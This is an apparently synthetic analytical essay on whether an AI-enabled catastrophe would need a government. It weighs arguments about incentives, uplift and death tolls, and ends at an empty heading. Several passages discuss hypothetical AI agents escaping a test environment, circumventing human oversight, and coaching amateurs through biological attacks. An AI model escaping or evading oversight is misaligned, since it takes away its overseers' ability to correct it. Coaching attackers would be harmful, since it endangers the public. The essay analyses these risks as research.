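# Would an AI-enabled catastrophe require a government? Arguments, historical evidence and risk assessments

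## What it means for a catastrophe to require a government

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to mass deaths through war, terrorism, accidents, or AI systems that people no longer control. Researchers disagree about the part governments play in these dangers. Some hold that powerful technologies cause mass deaths mainly when governments use them, and they expect the same of AI. Others think a small group, an AI system, or the accumulated harm from many firms could cause mass deaths without a government ordering it. If only governments can kill a million people, policymakers should put most of their effort into limiting governments, and restricting what the public can do with an AI model matters much less.

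Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. "Government" can mean the body that ordered the killing or one that only funded the laboratory. "Require" can mean that a catastrophe could not happen without a government, or only that governments have done most of the killing until now.

### Sizes and actors

A *mass-casualty event* here is one that kills thousands of people or more, and a *catastrophe* is an event or process that kills a million or more. There is no standard threshold for either. Published thresholds range from dozens of deaths to a tenth of humanity, and the choice largely determines whether a catastrophe would require a government. Small groups have killed dozens of people many times, but no war has killed 800 million, which is about a tenth of humanity today.

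A *state actor* is a government, its armed forces and agencies, or a group acting on its orders. A *non-state actor* is an individual, group or company not acting on a government's orders. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004), which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, similarly defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

People who work for a government but act without its approval are hard to classify. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafted the standard articles on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act, attributed officials' conduct to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. Under that rule, a general who launches an unauthorised strike is a state actor. A government scientist who takes a pathogen home for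 his own purposes looks more like a non-state actor who has a government's equipment.

### Four roles for a government

A government *directs* a harm when it orders the act or knowingly carries it out. Paying the people who do it is not enough. The legal test case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States backed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. According to the International Law Commission, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but attributed the contras' acts to it only in certain instances where it had taken part and given directions. A later tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a less strict test, "overall control", which still required more than "the mere financing and equipping" of forces.

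A government *enables* a harm when it built, funded or leaked the thing that caused it but did not order the harm. It *fails to prevent* a harm when it could have stopped it but did not. The Security Council's resolution sets a separate duty for each case. States must not give any support to non-state actors who seek such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against them. Where the difference does not matter, *enabling state* covers both.

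A government can also *race* a rival and so lead others to take risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists competition as a source of danger because it could push nations and companies to deploy unsafe systems, even though doing so is in nobody's interest. The government that starts the race may never hurt anyone itself, because the harm may come from a rival or contractor that cuts testing short. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that civil and proxy wars could also create pressure to field AI systems before anyone has made them controllable, though it calls this its most speculative hypothesis. Companies also race each other without any government involved, so a race alone does not show that a government played a part.

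One event can involve every government role except direction. Suppose a government fears that a rival is ahead and hurries a programme that uses AI to study dangerous pathogens. A technician sells a sample to a cult, the police ignore a warning, the cult releases the pathogen, and two million people die. No government directed the attack, but one enabled it and failed to prevent it, and that government was careless partly because it was racing its rival.

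Whether that catastrophe "required" a government depends on which roles count. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, described cyber attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct, and argued that for policymakers "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?". That is sensible advice for deciding whom to sanction, but a poor test of whether a catastrophe requires a government. Governments claim authority over nearly all the inhabited world, so nearly every man-made disaster is one that some government failed to prevent. If failing to prevent a catastrophe counts as a role, the claim that an AI-enabled catastrophe would require a government is almost trivially true, and we learn nothing about AI from it.

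The claim that a catastrophe requires a government is substantive when it means that the victims would not have died without a government's order. Another version worth considering is that non-state actors can kill on this scale only with things that states made first.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that an AI catastrophe needs a government may be making any of these claims:

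- A state is necessary: without a directing state there will be no catastrophe.
- States are the likelier cause: if a catastrophe comes, a state probably directed it.
- States account for most expected deaths, once each possible event counts in proportion to its probability.
- States have caused most deaths so far.

A single counterexample would disprove the claim that a catastrophe strictly requires a government. It is easier to defend the probabilistic claim that a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about unless a state directs it.

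The other three can also differ from one another. Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed, and the severity of a success. The same calculation works for governments. The following example uses invented numbers, chosen only to illustrate the point.

| | Attempts per century | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of a catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
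|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 10% | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Small groups | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | 500 million | about 5 million |

Suppose also that in the previous century governments in this world killed 100 million people and small groups killed 20,000. Then states have caused most deaths so far and are ten times more likely than small groups to cause the next catastrophe. But a state is not necessary, since small groups have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they account for about 96% of the expected deaths. An estimate of expected deaths based on the historical record would therefore be badly wrong.

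If we swap the two severities, so that governments threaten 500 million people and small groups 2 million, governments account for 50 million expected deaths and small groups for about 20,000. Every claim then holds except the claim that a government is necessary.

Raising the small groups' chance of success in the table from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, with the historical record unchanged, increases their chance of causing a catastrophe to nearly 10%, about the same as the governments'. The expected deaths they cause rise to about 50 million.

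A change of that kind is what the word *uplift* refers to: the increase in an actor's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI, compared with other tools. The comparison is part of the definition. An AI model that repeats what a library book already explains gives no uplift to someone who can use the library. Governments can gain uplift too, but an actor that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a great deal of room. (A government might still use AI to make more attempts, or worse ones.)

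### Three routes without a directing state

**A small group using AI** could be a cult, a criminal gang, a company or one person. Torres (2016) argued in *Agential Risks* that a dangerous tool does nothing until an agent uses it, "through error or terror", and that far more agents could cause an existential disaster by accident than would want to cause one. This route therefore includes careless laboratories as well as terrorists.

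**An AI system acting on its own.** Torres considers a system that reaches human-level intelligence to be an agent rather than a tool. The nearer-term worry is *AI agents* in the engineering sense, which are systems that use tools, such as a computer, to take a series of actions toward a goal. In a *loss of control*, an AI system pursues goals without human direction, and people cannot readily stop it.

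Official definitions of loss of control differ on how permanent the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term only to systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU wording does not imply the loss is irreversible.

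An AI agent that escaped its test environment and did damage for a week before engineers shut it down could meet the EU definition but not the other. Stix and colleagues instead propose three grades of loss of control. "Deviation" causes harm that people contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction. A system that killed a million people before anyone stopped it would cause a catastrophe, but on this scale the loss of control would be bounded.

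In cases of **diffuse harm**, many separate users or firms together cause death on a large scale, but none of them intends the total death toll. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the flash crash of 2010 as a small financial precedent. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

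Their hypothetical lethal version unfolds more slowly. Companies automate their management because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they are all fast, and eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing form a loop that needs no human input. Boards can no longer tell whether their firms serve people. By the time it is clear that the firms do not, everyone depends on them for basic needs, and farmland and drinking water are running out. Critch and Russell present this as a story, but no step in it requires anyone to intend harm or a government to act.

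The routes overlap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust in the system. The passive kind is hard to tell from diffuse harm. A small group might also release an AI agent on purpose and then lose control of it.

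Most existing classifications of AI risk were not designed to separate states from other actors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the field into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend) and systemic harm, and its misuse category includes both nation states and lone individuals. Critch and Russell distinguish "criminal weaponization" from "state weaponization", but only among creators of AI who intend harm. They put a government that causes mass death through indifference in the same category as an indifferent company.

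### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of past deaths by perpetrator bear directly only on the claim that states have caused most deaths so far. Using them to estimate expected deaths requires assuming that future deaths will have the same causes in similar proportions. That assumption is weak where death tolls have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total, because a century of records may not include the event that would dominate the total. The counts also depend on the rules for attributing deaths. Under the International Law Commission's articles, when a rebel movement becomes the new government, its earlier conduct counts as an act of that state.

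Histories of particular technologies can show whether a government directed a catastrophe or enabled it, which a total alone cannot. They can record who built a weapon, who used it, and how long it remained under government control.

Failed attempts by non-state groups are evidence about the success rate, and it is useful to know the step at which each group failed. AI that helps with chemistry does not help a group that the police have already infiltrated. There are also few cases. Ten failures in ten independent tries would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of about one in four, so a short list of failures is too little evidence to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. In the invented world above, the result depends almost entirely on which of those rates is correct.

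Researchers have used formal models to try to fill the gap. Many are *risk chains*, in which an actor must pass a series of steps, each with its own chance of success, before harm occurs. These models make assumptions explicit and show which ones most affect the result, but the inputs must come from elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues warn that their own ratings express confidence that a quantity will rise, not how much it will rise. Such ratings cannot be used to rank governments against small groups.

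Trials can measure how much AI helps with parts of a task under controlled conditions, and forecasts collect people's judgements about the whole task. Observed uses of AI are the most concrete evidence, but so far the hardest to extrapolate to larger harms. One incident in which an AI system did harm without a government's backing would show that such harm is possible, but not how close it could come to causing a million deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, judged the evidence on AI-generated media and cyber vulnerabilities robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

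Laws, treaties and company frameworks show which dangers legislators and firms thought worth guarding against, but they are weak evidence of which dangers are largest. A government that writes rules about terrorists but none about its own army may have weighed the two risks, or it may have preferred not to restrict itself.

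## The case that governments are the main danger, and the case against it

The argument that governments are the main danger from AI comes in pieces, from writers who were mostly arguing about something else. Put together, it looks like this:

- Governments gain a lot from building dangerous technology before their rivals do, and lose little from deaths abroad or after the next election.
- Only a few powerful institutions can afford to build something that kills a million people.
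- When people have killed one another on that scale, governments have usually given the order.
- So if AI contributes to a catastrophe, a government will probably have directed it.

The conclusion is only about likelihood. The premise about past killing rests on death counts. The premises about incentives and resources give reasons to expect that pattern to continue, and someone could accept the death counts but reject both of these premises.

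### What governments gain and what they ignore

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) uses an argument about incentives to answer people who want governments to control AI because they fear it. Officials respond to voters and lobbies in their own country, and only while they hold office. Almost all the harm from a global disaster would fall on other countries or come after those officials leave office, so Tabarrok expects governments to ignore it, as he thinks they ignore climate change when they subsidise fossil fuels. But a military lead over a rival brings benefits quickly and at home, so he expects governments to put AI into their armed forces, police and propaganda, whatever rules they write for private companies.

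His main example is nuclear technology. Governments regulated it strictly, but they cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He writes that every major geopolitical flashpoint today has at least one nuclear-armed side, and that the nuclear power industry is worse than stagnant.

The nuclear record is less one-sided than that. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, shares Tabarrok's dislike of heavy regulation and agrees that it held back nuclear power. But he reports that the world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He partly credits international efforts, though he says their effect is impossible to separate from that of the weapons' enormous cost. Government control of nuclear materials may also help explain why no private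 group has a bomb. If so, the fact that only states have nuclear weapons is partly a result of the restrictions, and we can't treat it as a general rule about which actors are dangerous.

Tabarrok's view of how rivalry affects governments has better support. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes policymakers in many countries who, since 2022, have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. Abiri thinks they are wrong and wants stronger regulation. Tabarrok agrees with Abiri that fear of a rival pushes governments toward risk, but wants governments to keep out.

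Tabarrok sees dangers from AI that don't depend on governments. He grants that private companies harm others and that competition may push them to move too fast. He also treats AI systems acting against human interests as a separate danger, which he thinks governments might worsen by training larger models with less skill in safety. His essay supports the claim that governments are the more likely cause of a catastrophe, but not the claim that a catastrophe requires a government.

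### Replies to Tabarrok

The most direct reply to Tabarrok's essay came from David Mathers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss AI risk. He argued that regulating private AI and militarising AI are separate decisions. A government could leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, or it could restrict OpenAI and spend just as much. On LessWrong, another site where people discuss AI risk, a commenter called quetzal_rainbow made a similar point, writing that a lack of regulation does not stop governments from working on AI and that anyone who wants them to stop needs a law prohibiting it.

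These replies weaken Tabarrok's case against regulation much more than they weaken his view of governments. If a government will militarise AI whether or not it regulates companies, it is dangerous either way.

Mathers also argued that slowing commercial research could slow military use, because companies do much of the basic science for commercial reasons. Even a rule meant only to protect voice actors from AI competition would hold back the armed forces if it held back those companies. Thierer likewise observes that civilian products such as self-driving cars and household robots drive much of the progress in robotics that armies can use. This is a problem for Tabarrok, who predicts that government control would slow AI overall but speed up its most dystopian uses relative to the rest. For that to happen, governments would have to keep military research going while civilian research slowed.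 They did this with nuclear weapons because they ran the research themselves. With AI, they would have to exempt their contractors from the rules or take over the work. Either is possible, but Tabarrok needed to argue that governments would do one or the other.

Other replies disputed whether governments ignore global and long-term harms. Mathers noted that a member of President Biden's cabinet had picked Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, for one of the top posts at the US government's AI safety body. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote that his colleagues took both misuse and misalignment seriously, though he called this "contingent and precious". Neither example is strong evidence, because a government gives up almost nothing by appointing a few serious people. A commenter called tlevin gave better examples, including the bans on leaded petrol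 and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. CFC damage was slow and global, which is the kind of harm that Tabarrok expects governments to ignore.

tlevin named these bans in answer to an example that Tabarrok had used in his essay and repeated in the discussion. It was the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that environmentalists won in the 1970s. It has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, and he thinks it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. His lesson is that ordinary government incentives can turn even a successful campaign against its own purpose. tlevin objected that he would need to show that such failures outnumber the successes, or resemble AI more closely. Neither of them tried to count.

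On LessWrong, cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking only as far as the next election would trust companies that think only as far as the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies are better at weighing future costs, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the farm's sale price.

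That works for a farm, where the buyer bears the loss, but not for a catastrophe, because the most a company's owners can lose is the company. If its product has a small chance of killing a million people, nearly all of that harm would fall on people who own no shares, so investors have no reason to factor it into the share price. Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. On catastrophic risk, companies' and governments' incentives look bad in much the same way.

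Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that the essay ignored the view of regulation's advocates that regulation often misfires but the world is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo disagreed, and thought that heavy regulation had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarian rule or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI systems do what people intend. In the second case, the government would be an enabling state.

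### Who can afford to build it

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge scholar who studies how societies collapse, argued in a 2021 article that big institutions drive existential risk because everybody else has too few resources to make a difference (summarised in FJehn, 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*). Individuals don't build nuclear weapons, and one person's way of life has no meaningful effect on atmospheric carbon dioxide.

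FJehn gives figures showing that there are few important actors. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and seven other countries hold the rest. 28 companies make and maintain the American weapons. About 100 producers account for the great majority of carbon dioxide emissions. Very few companies build powerful new AI models, and FJehn lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the biggest.

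Kemp sums up his view by saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power", a line that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes from one of his articles. In 2025 he published *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse. In an interview that year, published in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he called the groups responsible "agents of doom" and named the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry.

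Two of those three are industries, and the other is partly one. Kemp's argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about cults and lone attackers, but no reason to worry about governments instead of companies. FJehn goes further and writes that Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, with the institutions behind them, pose a far greater threat than terrorist groups do. Both men are private citizens. If an AI company caused a catastrophe on its own initiative, that would confirm Kemp's view of the danger but disprove the claim that a catastrophe requires a government.

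The argument has a second gap, which matters more for AI than for Kemp's other examples. A government that builds a nuclear weapon keeps it, but a company that builds an AI model sells millions of people access to it. Training the most powerful models takes enormous resources, but using one may cost no more than a monthly subscription. We can therefore use the short list of builders to identify who could restrain the technology and who would be to blame for releasing it carelessly, but not who will use it. FJehn accepts that some of the routes to catastrophe might come within reach of individuals in the future, and the opposing case starts from that possibility.

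### Ability and the wish to kill

The argument on the other side also has a simple form:

- Killing on a mass scale takes both the ability and the wish to do it.
- Very few people outside governments have had both.
- AI could give the ability to people who already have the wish.
- Some of them would use it.
- So a catastrophe could happen without a government directing it.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The weapons of the twentieth century, he wrote, needed large programmes, and nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and secret information. Using the new technologies would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also thought self-replication would make it worse,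 since an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself.

Joy had Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in mind, and wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski killed three people and injured many others in a 17-year bombing campaign, and one of his bombs gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid compared his essay to the predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every house and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Confident forecasts about technology deserve suspicion, and no individual has yet killed on a mass scale with any of Joy's three technologies. But the comparison doesn't identify a faulty step in his argument. To find one, we need to know why knowledge alone has not yet been enough for an individual to kill on that scale.

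In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quotes Joy's essay at length. He offers the explanation that ability and the wish to kill may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. People like that rarely want to kill strangers, while a disturbed loner who may want to lacks the necessary skills.

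The exceptions he lists are Kaczynski, the cult Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. None of them attacked with a contagious agent. (If Ivins was responsible, he was a non-state actor whose profession was government-funded defence research, so even the exceptions are not all free of the state.)

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that ability and the desire to attack are negatively correlated. Amodei attributes this to a selection effect. When an attack is hard to carry out, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not. He predicts that once attacks become easy, many less capable people will carry them out, as they already do with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

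Amodei also implicitly corrects Joy by arguing that published knowledge was not enough. Genomes are freely available, he writes, but some key steps and much of the practical know-how are not, and an amateur who gets stuck has nobody to ask. He worries that an AI model could now provide this missing help by coaching an ordinary person over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer through a computer problem.

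Kemp's argument depends on dangerous projects needing large institutions, but Amodei thinks a rented model could replace an institution's trained staff. It couldn't provide laboratories, materials or freedom from police attention, so which case is stronger depends on how much of the difficulty has come from a shortage of expertise.

Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That is a large increase, but it would still leave a tiny chance tiny. If small groups succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, tripling their success rate would still mean more than 3,000 failures for every success. Amodei's argument depends much more on how he expects the models to improve. He thought that, without safeguards, they were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a degree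 in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process.

Some people have had both the ability and the wish to kill millions. FJehn cites a 2020 report by Althaus and Baumann, who argue that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin combined malevolent personalities with the power of a state. Someone who sees governments as the main danger could therefore accept that ability and malice rarely occur in the same person, and add that when they do, that person is usually a head of government.

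Amodei also worries about governments, and he is more worried about them seizing power than about small groups doing so. But he thinks an actor can cause destruction without being stronger than everyone else, which seizing power requires. It only has to find something that is easier to cause than to stop, and then the most numerous actors matter most. He puts biological attacks in this category because a disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is less worried about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up with them.

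### Whether anyone would use it

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, and one he has rarely seen raised, is that AI models may become useful to attackers in principle without many attackers choosing to use them. Most people who commit mass murder alone are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack might infect the attacker, would not appeal to someone with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It might also take months of patient work, which most such people could not sustain even with help.

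He adds in a footnote that mass murder seems to follow fashions. In the 1970s and 1980s serial killers were common in the United States and copied one another. Mass shootings became more common in later decades, without any change in technology to explain the switch.

FJehn's essay has more support for this objection. It describes a 2023 study in which Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for groups that both wanted to destroy humanity and could do it, and found none. Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo and concluded that they did not want to end the human race. They expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan.

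However, these findings concern extinction, which is a much higher threshold than a million deaths. FJehn describes a test for truly apocalyptic people, which is whether they would press a button that killed everyone. Someone who plans to rule the survivors would refuse, but might still accept a very large number of deaths.

Amodei answers that a shortage of willing attackers is "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed loners can change for no reason at all, and ideological terrorists already put in long, patient effort, as the September 11 hijackers did. Advances in biology may also let attackers choose their victims, which would remove one deterrent. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. But the motive "only has to materialize once", and he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

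This answer depends heavily on how likely each person is to attempt an attack, which nobody knows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people have access to a model that could guide them through an attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is then about 10% a year, and 63% over a decade. If each person's chance is one in a billion, the chance over the decade drops to 1%. The chance of a successful attack would be lower in both cases, because attempts can fail.

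The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but if Amodei is right that murder follows fashions, people's decisions influence one another. Attempts would then come in clusters. There might be none for decades, and then one well-publicised attack could inspire many more.

Wide access could be dangerous even without malice. Torres (2016), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined people who each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally setting off a civilisation-ending device. About 460 such people would make disaster 99% likely within the decade. This applies more to laboratories than to chatbots, since a person must have something deadly before they can release it by mistake. AI would increase the danger if it led many more people to do hazardous experiments for ordinary reasons.

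### What would refute each premise

Except for the first premise of the opposing case, which is close to true by definition, the premises of both cases are empirical.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Governments ignore costs that fall abroad or in the future | Several cases in which governments paid a high price to prevent harm mainly to foreigners or later generations |
| Only a few institutions can build the means of killing a million people | A small group that built such a means with its own money and staff |
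| Governments directed most past killing on this scale | Death counts in which other causes dominate under any reasonable rule for assigning blame |
| Ability and the wish to kill rarely meet outside governments | Evidence that many capable people have tried, and that the police or bad luck stopped them |
| AI could supply the missing ability | Trials of the whole task in which amateurs with the best AI models do no better than amateurs without them |
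| Some people would use that ability | A long period of wide access to capable models without safeguards, and no attempts |

The premise about incentives is hard to test because its defenders can explain away almost any counterexample. They can say that governments may have dismantled nuclear weapons because they were expensive, or that CFCs may have been easy to replace. To test the premise properly, Tabarrok would have to say in advance how large a sacrifice he thinks governments would refuse to make.

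The premise that some people would use the ability has a different problem, which is that nobody can responsibly test it, since a test would mean giving everyone a dangerous model and waiting. Anthropic and some other companies block requests for help with biological weapons, so a decade without attacks could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody wanted to attack. Even without safeguards, if attempts were independent of one another, thirty years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one attempt every ten years.

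## Who has done the killing: counts of deaths by perpetrator

Death counts can help test the premise that governments directed most past killing on this scale. Most of the numbers come from two projects. Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, covered the twentieth century and counted only the victims of governments. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, covers the years since 1989 and also counts the victims of rebels, militias and gangs.

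### Killing by governments in the twentieth century

Rummel called killing by governments *democide*, which he defined in *Democide in Totalitarian States* as "the murder of any person or people by a government". The term excludes soldiers killed in battle. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) estimated that democide killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed 128 million of these deaths to the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China, including 62 million to the Soviet Union alone.

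Rummel collected more than 8,000 published estimates of particular killings, rather than working from archives or mass graves. He compared the low and high figures and settled on a number in between. His totals are only as reliable as those estimates, some of which were poor. He admitted his figures for Mexico were little better than informed guesses. According to *Rummel's Law*, an encyclopedia article about his work, critics object to his method and point out that his totals for Communist governments are higher than most scholars'.

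Rummel also changed his mind about what to count. On a page of his website called *20th Century Democide*, he raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million by making two changes:

- He added 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously counted as zero.
- He added 50 million deaths under colonial rule, for which his earlier figure was 870,000.

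These two decisions account for a third of his new total. Mao's government caused the famine through its farm policies, but the famine is hard to classify because historians disagree about how much Mao knew and when. If he knew people were starving and kept taking their grain, the government knowingly carried out the harm and so directed it, but if he didn't know, it was an enabling state. The colonial figure is a round number more than fifty times the one it replaced, which suggests nobody knows the true toll to within tens of millions.

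In his last book, Rummel raised the total again, to 272 million, and said that it could be over 400 million. His estimates would have to be enormously wrong for governments to be a minor cause of violent death. Dropping the famine and colonial revisions and halving the rest still leaves 87 million victims, about twice the 41 million people Rummel thought died in combat in all the century's wars. Government armies also caused many of those combat deaths.

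His total doesn't show what share of all killing governments did, because he didn't count anyone else's victims. He also interpreted "government" broadly. His entry for the People's Republic of China begins in 1928, 21 years before that state existed, so it includes killings by Mao's forces while they were still rebels.

### Killing since 1989

UCDP uses news reports, other contemporary sources and academic research to count deaths from organised violence, which it sorts into three categories. *State-based conflict* has a government on at least one side. *Non-state conflict* is fighting between non-government armed groups, such as drug cartels. *One-sided violence* is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group. UCDP records it when that government or group kills at least 25 civilians in a year.

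| Category | Deaths, 1989–2025 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | 2.6 million | 153,000 |
| One-sided violence | 1.3 million | 76,500 |
| Non-state conflict | 400,000 | 14,500 |
| Total | 4.2 million | 244,600 |

The long-run figures are rounded and come from Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), updated this October. Civil wars account for 2.1 million of the state-based deaths, and wars between states for 510,000. The 2025 figures come from UCDP's newest annual release, which Uppsala University announced in June (*UCDP*, 2026), and from Rustad's *Conflict Trends* report (2026), which uses the same data.

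More than half of the one-sided killing since 1989 happened in Rwanda over about 100 days in 1994. UCDP's best estimate for the genocide is 759,800 deaths, though it warns that the number is highly uncertain. Soldiers, the Presidential Guard and two militias were the main killers. UCDP's *Government of Rwanda* treats them all as parts of the government and attributes all of these deaths to it.

Without Rwanda, the total for one-sided violence falls to about 540,000 deaths over 37 years. In most years, governments kill relatively few civilians in this way, and rebels and militias tend to kill more. One-sided deaths rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, the most since 1994. Governments were responsible for fewer than 5,900 of the 2025 deaths, or about 8%, and most of the victims that year died in Sudan. UCDP senior analyst Therese Pettersson told NPR that both states and armed groups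 commit one-sided violence, and named Syria's government, the Islamic State and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) as examples (Arizona Public Radio, 2026).

The 8% figure for governments in 2025 is their share of deaths from one-sided violence, which covers only deliberate attacks on civilians, and not their share of all civilian killings. When an army bombards a city to hit an enemy and civilians die, UCDP counts those deaths under state-based conflict, and Rustad lists the bombardment of Gaza among the main causes of battle deaths in 2025. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) say in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* that poor information makes the ratio of civilians to combatants among the dead uncertain, especially where armies use artillery and air strikes in cities.

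Counts of civilian deaths can differ greatly between datasets. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, attributed 59% of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state armed groups and mobs. ACLED recorded just over 4,200 civilians killed by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in the first eleven months of the year and warned that this was probably a significant undercount. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), using the Uppsala data, says that tens of thousands of civilians died in October in the Sudanese city of El Fasher alone. ACLED published its figure only weeks after the massacre, which may explain part of the gap.

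Adding Rwanda to the state-based deaths gives about 3.4 million, or four fifths of UCDP's total since 1989. In all of these deaths, a government was either the killer or one of the sides fighting. We can't tell from the category totals how many people governments killed, because the totals don't separate the victims of each side in a civil war. UCDP's count also excludes deaths from the hunger and disease that wars cause, and most ordinary murders, which kill more people than armed conflict in a typical year and usually involve no government.

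No single war or massacre in these data reached a million deaths. Rwanda came closest, and a government directed it.

### Rebels and companies that ruled

The RSF, which carried out the killings in El Fasher, shows why it can be hard to sort perpetrators into states and non-state actors. UCDP classes it as non-state, and it doesn't act on a government's orders. But it has an army and territory, and it has had a government's help in the past. It grew out of the Janjaweed, a militia that Sudan's government used against rebels in Darfur in the 2000s. The Jamestown Foundation's *RSF Establishes Rival Government as Sudan's War Spirals* describes how the RSF and its allies signed a charter for their own government in February 2025 and now run a parallel state in western Sudan.

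UCDP reclassifies a rebel group as a government on the day it takes power. It counted the Rwandan Patriotic Front as a rebel group until July 1994 and as the Government of Rwanda afterwards. Rummel's entry for China and the International Law Commission's rule on successful rebels instead assign a rebel movement's earlier acts to the state it later runs. Neither approach is wrong, but the second attributes more deaths to governments because it counts earlier killings by rebels who later took power as state killings.

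The hardest cases for the claim that a catastrophe needs a government predate both datasets. In the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, a religious movement fought the Qing dynasty in a war that historians usually estimate killed at least 20 million people, largely through famine and disease. The movement began without the backing of a state, but soon had its own capital, army and officials. Killing by companies can be similarly hard to classify. King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal possession until 1908, and private firms there used armed guards to force villagers to collect rubber. We could count the deaths that followed as state killing, because Leopold was the sovereign, or as company killing, because firms did much of it for profit.

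All these groups controlled land and people, so the record better supports the claim that killing a million people has required a state-like organisation than the claim that it has required a recognised government. The distinction matters for AI because a terrorist cell is much less like a state than the RSF is. If AI makes it possible to kill on this scale without holding territory, these older cases are a poor guide to who could do it.

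### How quickly large events become rare

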